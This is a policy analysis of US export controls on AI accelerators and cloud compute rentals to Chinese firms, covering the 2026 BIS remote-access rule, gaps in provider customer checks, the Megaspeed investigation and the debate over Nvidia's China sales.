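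Chip suppliers are partly responsible for supervising cloud companies. The duty is the same for Nvidia, AMD and the companies that build their chips into servers, so a data centre can't avoid this supervision by switching from one American supplier to another.

#### Example – Adding chips from a second maker (illustrative case)

A data centre in Malaysia rents 400 H100s to a software company in Singapore. The company's parent is in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China.

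The rental amounts to 400 × 15,840 = 6.3 million TPP, which is below the limit. A year later, the data centre offers the same customer 300 of its existing AMD MI325Xs. These add 300 × 20,912 = 6.3 million TPP, bringing the total to 12.6 million.

The data centre now needs a licence, although it has not imported any chips for this customer and neither type of chip exceeds the limit alone. If the operator kept separate customer records for its Nvidia and AMD machines, it might not notice that the combined total exceeds the limit.

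How the limit works is less clear when a data centre has several restricted customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to the compute supplied to "a" restricted company. WilmerHale, however, writes that BIS counts the access that such companies, in the plural, receive at a site. On that reading, two unrelated customers could together exceed the limit even if neither did alone.

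WilmerHale consider the limit notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order. Still, the 750 H100s in the billing example, which have a TPP of 11.9 million and so fall just under the limit, could in a year do almost three times the computation that DeepSeek needed to pre-train V4 Flash.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese online shop could therefore rent thousands of accelerators to choose which products to show a customer, but not to write product descriptions, because the exemption excludes systems that generate new content. The operator could not tell from billing records which of these the shop was doing, so it would have to rely on the shop's word or look more closely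 at the work.

### Five countries, old rentals and open questions

The new licence requirement for advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider the risk to national security, the quality of the country's export controls and the country's cooperation with American investigators. Suppliers must report exempt shipments to American companies monthly, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, any other end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity. These reports would give regulators an inventory of American-owned accelerators in the five countries, including in-house chips such as TPUs.

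The Bureau of Industry and Security can add more countries, and it says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Holland & Knight reports a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain pre-approved parties.

Data centres that already supplied restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January, but companies must comply in the meantime. On 1 December, Holland & Knight and Jones Day still described the rule as in force and unamended.

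BIS also claims that the ban on chips "for an entity" in China already covered some rentals. In its view, exporters have needed a licence since 2023 if a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects contestable, and companies have good grounds for complaint because BIS's public advice had said for years that renting was not covered. As recently as May 2026, its guidance allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using their advanced chips "until further notice" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

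The new rule may also face a challenge over BIS's authority to issue it. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control chip rentals. BIS has a stronger case when it sets a condition on a chip export than when it tells a foreign company what services it may provide with chips it already owns. BIS (2026) says it issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

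### Arguments for and against cloud controls

Supporters argue that it makes no sense to stop a Chinese company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over the internet. Remote access is good enough for training frontier models and for much intelligence analysis, although a weapon that must react instantly needs its own chips. Supporters also say American AI companies will lose their lead sooner if Chinese competitors can train on the same hardware. Nvidia replies that access to American chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

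One objection Tan reports is that the problem is still small. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which he describes as enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. The claim about training seems too strong. If each chip matches 2.5 H100s, as those in Nvidia's GB200 system do on paper, the cluster equals 5,750 H100s. At 30 per cent utilisation, it could do the computation for V4 Pro's pre-training in about nine weeks. The largest American training runs need much more, and developers also need compute for experiments, but this cluster could produce a strong model.

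Supporters and opponents of cloud controls also disagree about timing. The Trump administration has used its control over chip licences to bargain with China, partly to secure rare-earth minerals. Supporters say that renting chips through the cloud weakens this leverage because Chinese companies can do without the physical chips. Opponents answer that the United States can impose cloud controls only once and should save them for a more dangerous moment. However, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce, which suggests that a control can remain useful in negotiations after it takes effect. Opponents also say that cloud controls would push China to make its own chips sooner, but the Chinese government already requires technology companies to use more domestic chips.

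Retaliation is a more serious concern. When the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, China restricted exports of rare earths, although American tariffs were also a cause. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that the remote-access rule came during a fragile truce, on the day President Trump left for a trip to Asia where he was to meet Xi Jinping. China could restrict rare earth exports in response to any new export control, so policymakers have to weigh that risk against how much computing power the control would deny.

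Cloud controls could also reduce the intelligence the United States collects. American law lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, which may give it some view of what Chinese developers are building. This argument against controls is fairly strong for data centres in the United States, but the November rule does not stop Chinese companies from renting there. The argument is weaker for foreign-owned data centres in Southeast Asia, where most of the known renting takes place. Customer checks would also produce some information, such as who rents large clusters and who owns the companies renting them.

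Most of the burden would fall on cloud providers. They would do most of the vetting because BIS already struggles to check physical exports. Their host countries would lose business and have to accept American rules at home. Not all of these countries reject the aim. Malaysia's trade ministry says the country will not let itself be used to get around export controls, and The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysian data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Tan suggests limiting the burden by starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing a customer only when its use passes a compute threshold.

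If the checks are too much trouble, foreign data centres may buy Chinese accelerators instead. A data centre that ran only on Ascend chips would have no American supplier asking about its customers. Tan considers this a limited danger for now because Chinese companies have few AI chips to export. The danger will grow if production catches up.

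## Gaps in customer checks when compute is rented from many providers

A cloud provider's records cover only the compute it rents out. A customer can rent from several providers, or through a company that resells someone else's capacity, so there may be no provider that knows how much compute the customer uses in total.

### Who rents out AI compute

The largest providers are general cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Together with Meta, these four owned 71 per cent of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. They bill most large customers directly, so they usually know who is using the chips, although they also sell through partners.

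Specialised GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, rent out accelerators and little else. The Information put Nvidia's financial exposure to them at more than $170 billion, and Anthropic's contract with Lambda alone is worth $35 billion. A neocloud with a few very large customers can easily identify them but may depend too heavily on their revenue to refuse one.

Some owners lease bare machines, on which customers install their own software, and others provide only co-location. Tan expects the whole Southeast Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and co-location there to grow 42 per cent faster than in the rest of the world.

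Resellers rent capacity in bulk and sell it on in smaller amounts, while marketplaces match owners of spare machines with renters. Neither needs to own chips. Their size is hard to measure because the capacity they sell also appears in the owners' figures.

| Provider | Who usually knows the end user | Who holds the main duty abroad under the BIS rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | The cloud, for direct customers | The cloud |
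| Specialised GPU cloud | The cloud, unless its customer resells | The cloud |
| Owner of bare machines | Often only the tenant | The owner |
| Reseller or marketplace | The last seller in the chain, if anyone | The owner or operator of the chips |

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) notes that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. The rental became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Amazon may well have known who the customer was, but the government had no routine way to find out.

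### Lawful rentals by Chinese companies

Chinese companies have a strong reason to rent advanced chips, because they cannot freely buy them even through foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed this restriction in May 2026, after companies had become unsure which rules still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy the chips, but BIS's public advice still treated renting them as outside the export rules.

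Tan describes several large rentals from this period. INF Tech used roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where customers often reserve capacity for five to seven years.

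If one Blackwell chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, Tencent rented about 50 times the November rule's limit of 758 H100s, and INF Tech rented nearly 8 times the limit.

These rentals were lawful under the advice BIS had published. BIS's disputed new reading of its 2023 rule may affect some of them, depending partly on how much of each site the customer rented.

The case of Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, is less clear. According to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*, the Trump administration accused it in July 2026 of using Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia, and CNBC reported in November that it had also sought access in Europe. Using rented chips was not in itself a violation at the time, so the accusation alone does not establish one.

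The total is much less certain than the individual deals. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting 670,000 H100 equivalents, which it says would increase China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent. INF Tech's and Tencent's rentals make up only about 6 per cent of those 670,000. The 60 per cent figure implies that China had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents of its own, which is close to what it made or bought legally. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the same rentals would add only about a third to China's compute if smuggled chips are included in what it already had.

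### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. That business was apparently lawful before November 2026. Investigators are instead examining whether the company sent advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so.

The company's assets rose roughly 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, and its revenue rose from nothing to more than $294 million, according to AP. Such growth is a reason to ask questions, but a company that had just bought thousands of accelerators to rent out might show the same pattern.

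The Korea Times gives a timeline from a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department took over the case as a criminal investigation.

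Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. Its home affairs ministry said the case concerned suspected false declarations about the purchase and export of servers, according to Financial Express' *Inside Nvidia's $600 billion crisis*. The authorities questioned Alice Huang, whom they identified as Megaspeed's chief executive at the time, but concluded there was not enough evidence that she had committed a crime. Malaysia is investigating whether chips left the country after arriving. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify that it complied with export rules.

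A complete count could show whether chips are missing, but investigators would also need Megaspeed's customer records to find out who had used the others.

### Services that fall outside a definition

Cloud companies sell compute in several forms, and a law may cover only some of them. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and runs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider manages the software and the customer supplies the data and settings. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished product, such as a chatbot.

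The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only infrastructure, according to IAPS. If BIS wrote rules under the act, a restricted company would need permission to rent bare machines to train a model. The same company could use the same chips through a managed training service without falling under the act. This gap is odd because managed service providers see more of a customer's work than infrastructure providers do.

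IAPS recommends adding platform services. The House version goes further and appears to include software services, which could give BIS authority over access to American AI models as well as chips. The Commerce Department has already tried to restrict such access by telling Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access, although it was unclear whether existing law covered people who only used the models over the internet.

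The November rule avoids most of this problem by counting the computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" restricted companies, whatever the service is called. It also covers access through an intermediary. But it applies only to foreign data centres, so managed training services in US data centres, such as those in Virginia, would remain uncovered under the Senate's narrow definition.

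A definition can also miss some customers. The Senate text covers foreign governments of concern, organisations located or headquartered in certain countries, and people under those countries' jurisdiction. According to IAPS's summary, it does not mention where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, whereas the November BIS rule does. A Singaporean subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen might therefore fall under the BIS rule but not clearly under the Senate text.

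### Resellers and hidden owners

Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents chips to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller serves a software company, which trains a model for a developer in Beijing. The data centre knows the reseller, and the reseller knows the software company, but only the software company deals with the developer. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises operators to ask both who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

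Mistakes accumulate when customer information passes through several companies. If each of three companies has an independent 90 per cent chance of identifying its own customer correctly and passing on the information, the data centre learns who the end customer is only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

Under the November rule, an operator cannot solve this problem by saying that its reseller refuses to answer. WilmerHale interprets the rule as presuming that an exporter knows of a violation if the data centre cannot provide enough information about its customers. Exporters therefore have good reason to avoid data centres that sell through long chains of resellers. A reseller that gives a false but convincing answer is harder to deal with than one that refuses to answer.

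Company registers do not always expose a customer's false answer. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) traces Megaspeed's ownership through public records. Megaspeed began in 2015 as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023, all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company that shares Alice Huang's Chinese name. By November 2023, the records showed a Singaporean businessman's company as the owner and no longer listed Huang as a director.

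Singapore's government nevertheless identified her as one of Megaspeed's "key controllers" when it described the investigation that began in 2025. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. A supplier that checked only the register in 2024 would have found a Singaporean owner. The ultimate-parent test in the US rules would have helped only if the supplier had also investigated who actually ran the company.

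### Providers and chips beyond American control

The November rule covers American chips in any foreign country, but it is hard to enforce. BIS can visit a foreign data centre only if the host government cooperates, and its main threat is to stop future deliveries. That threat may not worry a provider much if it already has all the chips it needs, at least until those chips are out of date.

That threat has no effect on a data centre that contains only Huawei accelerators, even though BIS maintains that using Ascend chips can violate US rules. By rated performance, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs reach the November limit of 12 million TPP. If Huawei exported 1 per cent of its expected 2026 output, those chips would be equivalent to about 8,800 H100s, more computing power than INF Tech rented in Indonesia.

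For a Chinese developer, renting Ascends abroad has little advantage over using them at home. The gap matters more for checks meant to stop anyone from using AI dangerously. If American providers refused a customer on safety grounds, the customer could turn to a provider with Ascends, and only that provider's own government could require it to refuse too.

### Splitting work between providers

Even accurate customer checks can miss a large user if the rule looks at each provider separately. Suppose that every provider must report customers who perform at least 10²⁶ operations. A customer performs exactly that many, divided equally between five providers:

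10²⁶ / 5 = 2 × 10²⁵ operations at each provider

None of the five providers has anything to report, although the customer's total has reached the threshold. In general, a customer who uses n providers can perform almost n × T operations without a report, where T is the threshold.

The table shows what each provider would observe if the work took 90 days on H100s at 30 per cent utilisation.

| Number of providers | Operations at each | H100s at each |
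|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 42,900 |
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8,600 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 4,300 |
| 20 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2,100 |

The rule's design is flawed because it applies a limit meant for a customer's total use to the share rented from each provider. Greater hardware diversity makes this flaw more serious if it brings new providers into the market. Greater diversity also makes it easier to use several providers at once, since a developer whose software runs on Nvidia, AMD and Google chips can rent from more of them.

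Pre-training is harder to split between data centres than some other work because the chips have to share results at every step. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so a full set of updates at two bytes per parameter takes up 3.2 terabytes. Sending that between two data centres over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take 256 seconds. Assuming each step otherwise takes 20 seconds, the training run would take nearly 14 times as long. Faster connections or less frequent exchanges would reduce the delay.

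Inference is much easier to divide among providers than pre-training, because each copy of a model can answer its users without contacting the others. The same is true of generating sample answers for reinforcement learning and running many small experiments. A threshold applied to each provider separately is therefore more likely to reveal a large pre-training run than a large inference service or research programme.

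The November rule handles splitting better than the rule in the example. Its limit is so low that a customer would need 57 separate data centres, each just under the limit, to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. It also counts linked sites as one data centre, and a training run that keeps sites in constant contact might create such a link. It is less clear whether two unrelated providers count as linked if their only connection is a shared customer.

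### Combining providers' reports

The most direct remedy is for a single agency to receive reports from every provider and total them by customer. Banks already collect information about their customers and report suspicious activity to the authorities. Issues in Science and Technology suggests similar reporting for cloud companies and argues that it would not give the government access to the private content of customers' work.

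The threshold for reporting has to be far below the total the agency wants to detect. If providers reported every customer who performed at least 10²⁴ operations, a customer would need more than 100 providers to perform 10²⁶ operations without appearing in any report. At 30 per cent utilisation, 10²⁴ operations take about 926,000 H100-hours. That would cost about $5 million at the $5.60 an hour used earlier, so small businesses and most university researchers would stay below the threshold.

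The agency would also need to know which customers have the same owner, because three subsidiaries of one company could otherwise look like three moderate users. Each report should therefore name the customer's ultimate parent company. Providers with different chips would have to report in the same unit, which could be chip-hours multiplied by the chip's total processing performance (TPP). Sending the reports to an agency instead of a shared industry database would keep Google and Amazon from learning how much compute their rivals use.

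Such a system could cover American providers and any foreign ones whose governments took part. Providers elsewhere might still supply much of a customer's compute.

### Duties on data-centre owners

Resellers can set up business with little more than a website, but someone has to own the chips and keep them running. A duty to check customers is therefore harder to avoid if it falls on the owner rather than the last seller. An owner also can't rent out more chips than it has, so inspectors can compare the number of chips on site with the customer records and ask about any capacity that has no named user.

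This would work best where the host government keeps its own records. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use would let inspectors check an owner's account against independent information. An owner of bare machines may know little about what its tenants do, but it can still report how many machines each tenant rents.

Governments can also attach duties to the sale of chips. The January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China requires the recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026). This requirement is weak because American officials must rely on a Chinese company's account of its customers in a country where they have little power to inspect. Singapore's authorities, by contrast, let American agents take part in the checks on Megaspeed.

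### Conditions set by chip sellers

Nvidia introduced its own restriction around the time of the November rule. CNBC, citing two people familiar with private communications, reported that Nvidia would not sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers. UA.News adds that the Financial Times had earlier reported a similar oral instruction from Nvidia to reserve at least 51 per cent of services in future contracts for customers outside China.

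Nvidia's condition limits a share of the buyer's business, whereas the BIS rule limits an amount of compute. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 50,000 of them to Chinese companies without breaking Nvidia's condition, although that is about 66 times the BIS limit. A small provider that rented all 400 of its H100s to one Chinese company would be under the BIS limit but would break Nvidia's condition. A Chinese company could also rent just under half the capacity of each of several providers without any of them breaking the condition, which is the same weakness that a reporting threshold has when it applies to each provider separately.

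Some companies that sell Nvidia chips have since told neoclouds that they must exclude all Chinese customers to keep buying, according to a CNBC report of 26 November relayed in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. This goes beyond the law, which allows small rentals without a licence. The sellers were probably trying to avoid having to prove that a neocloud's Chinese business was small enough.

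A condition set by a private supplier works as long as losing that supplier would cost the buyer more than losing the customers the condition excludes. A neocloud with a few Chinese customers will probably give them up. One that earns most of its money from Chinese companies may prefer to switch to AMD, if AMD has chips to sell and does not set the same condition.

The seller also has to be willing to lose business. Singh reports that sellers were looking for new buyers for GPUs originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. While chips are scarce, other buyers will take them and the seller loses little. If supply catches up with demand, a seller who refuses a customer will lose a sale, possibly to a competitor.

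Nvidia's record with Megaspeed is another reason not to rely on sellers alone. Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*, and Nvidia stopped supplying it only after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang (no relation). He was back in the post by 25 November, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026).

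A neocloud cannot avoid the BIS limit by switching to AMD. But below that limit, only the sellers' own conditions restrict the neocloud, and those are likely to weaken first when another supplier offers better terms.

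## The case for selling chips abroad to keep developers on CUDA

Nvidia spent years lobbying to sell more chips to China before it began limiting its customers' Chinese business. The company and its allies in the Trump administration argued that these sales would preserve American influence over AI hardware, because developers who use Nvidia's chips write their software for CUDA. If they are right, export controls speed up the shift to other chips, and that shift makes several other controls harder to apply.

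### The argument in four steps

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters before a meeting with Republican senators in December 2025 that "we need to be able to compete around the world", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He added that "we can't degrade the chips that we sell to China", because China would not accept them. He also said that export controls had not slowed Chinese AI.

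Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended H200 sales a month later. He said allowing them under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had made similar arguments in 2025.

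The full argument has four steps:

1. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips keep writing for CUDA.
2. Their code, bug reports and experience make CUDA more useful to everyone, which attracts more developers.
3. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lose customers, and with them money and opportunities to learn.
4. The United States keeps leverage, because it can threaten to cut off a product on which Chinese companies depend.

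The Daily Upside's *Nvidia H200 Exports Boost Odds of a World* says the aim is to get Chinese companies "hooked on the American stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, US officials seem to have concluded that selling H200s could slow China's push for independence while newer chips stayed off limits.

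Critics think selling chips abroad gives away too much. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, called compute "our main advantage" and said that giving it up makes a world running on Chinese AI more likely. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to Chinese military companies (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia had said earlier that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, according to the Washington news outlet Roll Call. Both claims could be true if the buyers were companies with military ties.

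Much of the dispute comes down to whether an Nvidia chip sold to China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total.

### Whether a sale takes a customer from Huawei

Huawei cannot make enough accelerators to meet demand. If a Chinese company buys an Nvidia H200 instead of a Huawei Ascend, another company will buy the Ascend, so Huawei loses no sales.

Suppose customers prefer Nvidia's chips. If D is China's total demand, N the number of chips Nvidia sells there and K the number Huawei can make, then

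Huawei's sales = the smaller of K and D − N

#### Example – The same sale with and without a shortage (illustrative figures)

China wants 3 million accelerators, and all of them are equally powerful.

| Huawei can make | Nvidia sells | Huawei sells | China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| 3 million | 0 | 3 million | 3 million |
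| 3 million | 1 million | 2 million | 3 million |

During the shortage, Nvidia's sales double China's chip supply without reducing Huawei's sales. Nvidia would have to sell more than 2 million chips before Huawei lost a customer. Once Huawei can meet all of the demand, each Nvidia sale replaces one of Huawei's.

China's current position is closer to the first two rows. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. These chips would add roughly two-thirds as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

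Nvidia's sales could still hurt Huawei by forcing it to charge less, which would leave it less money for research. They could also keep customers used to CUDA until Huawei can supply enough chips. That long-term version of the argument is more plausible, but it requires years of steady sales, which neither government has allowed.

Demand for Nvidia's chips also exceeds supply, so selling one to a developer in Shanghai may leave a developer in Texas or India without one, and CUDA would then gain one user but lose another. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) notes that TSMC makes the H200's generation and the newer Blackwell chips on the same class of process, so the two may compete for factory capacity. The January 2026 export policy requires that sales to China not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.

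### Whether Nvidia chips slow the move to CANN

DeepSeek's history partly supports both sides. When the company reportedly failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could go back to Nvidia, and Huawei lost the chance to fix its training software with one of its most demanding users. DeepSeek also published its method for overlapping calculation and communication only for CUDA, so Nvidia's other customers benefited from Chinese engineering, as step two predicts.

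But access to Nvidia's chips did not stop DeepSeek from having V4 ready for Ascend on release day. Access may even help with porting, because the AI agent that Chen and colleagues tested needed a working Nvidia version of a program to improve the Ascend version. Access probably delays training on Huawei's chips more than it delays inference.

CANN caught up with CUDA on first-day support in the fifteen months between R1 and V4, when Nvidia's legal sales of AI chips to China almost stopped. The timing fits the claim that denying China chips speeds up porting, but it is hard to interpret because, in the same period, Huawei published CANN's source code, AI agents got better at writing kernels, and the Chinese government pressed companies to buy domestic chips.

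Chinese developers also had plenty of Nvidia hardware still. Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia's sales to China, including Hong Kong, rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024. China's share of the company's revenue halved from 26 to 13 per cent only because sales elsewhere grew faster.

Chinese developers can also keep using CUDA by renting chips abroad instead of importing them. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the rate of the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales to China would total less than $10 billion a year. If Jefferies is roughly right, foreign data centres were doing much more than direct sales to keep Chinese developers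 on CUDA.

### The H20 and H200 as a test

US policy since 2025 has tested the first step of the argument, because Washington twice reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia.

| Quarter ending | US policy | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Licence required for the H20 from April | No H20s |
| October 2025 | H20 allowed in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds | About $50 million of H20s |
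| July 2026 | H200 licences granted in May | H200s worth less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue |
| October 2026 | H200 still allowed with a licence | $2.4 billion of licensed chips |

The White House announced the 15 per cent arrangement, which also covered AMD, in August 2025. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not yet published a regulation to put it into effect, according to Fortune (2025). The company estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if the political problems were resolved. It sold about $50 million worth, out of total revenue of $57 billion, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

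By then the main obstacle was in China. The country's internet regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα* quotes Huang's reply that Nvidia can serve a market only if the country wants it to.

Huang's remark about degraded chips suggests that the H20 may have failed because it was too weak. The H200 tested this explanation. Asia Financial's *ByteDance, Alibaba 'Looking to Place Big Orders' For Nvidia's H200*, citing Reuters, reports that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Trump approved its sale in December 2025, and the United States later cleared ten Chinese companies to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

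Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, but the Chinese government let in only some of them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough electricity to run them. Roll Call reported in September that Nvidia had described interest in the H200 licences as low.

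On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H20 and H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. December press reports of the halt refer to this announcement. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

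A better chip therefore solved the problem Huang had identified, but sales still depended on a government that did not want its companies to rely on American technology.

### "Near zero" and $2.4 billion

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in December 2026 that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero. In the same week, Eastland reported that Nvidia had made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The figures are compatible because they cover different periods.

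"Near zero" comes from a company statement in August. In the quarter to July, Nvidia's H200 sales in China were less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The $2.4 billion came in the next quarter and includes all licensed Hopper products. It was about 2.2 per cent of that quarter's data-centre revenue, which Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives as $107.6 billion. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its August forecast, and again in its forecast for the quarter to January.

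These sales are too small to account for the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. In the two quarters after it received the licences, Nvidia took in at most about $3.3 billion from licensed chips in China, which would be $5,500 each for 600,000 H200s. Based on prices reported by CNA, an eight-chip H200 server sold in mainland China for about $300,000 in late 2025, or more than $37,000 per chip, including the rest of the machine. Nvidia may not have booked most of the stockpile as sales, or may have counted some of it under intermediaries in other countries. The estimate of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, could also be too high.

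Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards could keep far more Chinese developers on CUDA than the H200 has, if they arrive. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of the cards, which are weak enough to comply with US export rules. The order is worth over $35 billion at list prices. Kress's announcement does not cover these cards because it concerned licensed Hopper products. However, the regulator's action against the RTX Pro 6000D shows that an order may not lead to a delivery.

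### Purchasing pressure from Beijing

Something other than price and performance is keeping Chinese companies from importing H200s in large numbers. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers were paying these prices while hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s sat in Hong Kong.

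The Chinese government has pressed companies in several ways to use domestic chips. In 2025 it barred data centres with state funding from buying Nvidia's AI chips. That December, regulators considered requiring companies that wanted H200s to show that they were also buying Chinese accelerators. In July 2026 officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips for training but should favour Chinese processors for inference. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each.

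This policy reserves much of the inference market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals while letting developers train on Nvidia chips that no Chinese company can yet match. The lock-in argument depends on nearly the opposite. Nvidia's sales add to China's capacity for training, where it is weakest, and take few customers from Huawei in inference, where its chips are already good enough.

Supporters of sales can fairly reply that the Chinese government would have no reason to restrict Nvidia's chips unless they threatened domestic suppliers. The restrictions suggest that Chinese officials also believe CUDA creates dependence. But they mean that the United States cannot create that dependence just by granting licences.

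### How much leverage dependence would give

The fourth step faces a dilemma. A threat to cut off Nvidia's chips is weak if developers can move their software easily and can get other chips. If moving is hard, a cut-off does more damage, but developers and their government also have more reason to prepare an alternative.

Suppose it costs C to port a company's software in advance. If the United States cuts off supply before the company has prepared, the company loses L, and it puts the chance of that at p. Preparing is worthwhile if

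p × L > C

#### Example – Two levels of portability (illustrative figures)

If porting is hard, it might cost a company $20 million, and a cut-off might cost an unprepared company $400 million. The company should port its software in advance if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 5 per cent.

If AI agents reduce the cost of porting to $2 million and let the company recover quickly, its loss might be only $20 million. It would then prepare if it put the chance of the United States carrying out its threat above 10 per cent, but the threat would have lost most of its force.

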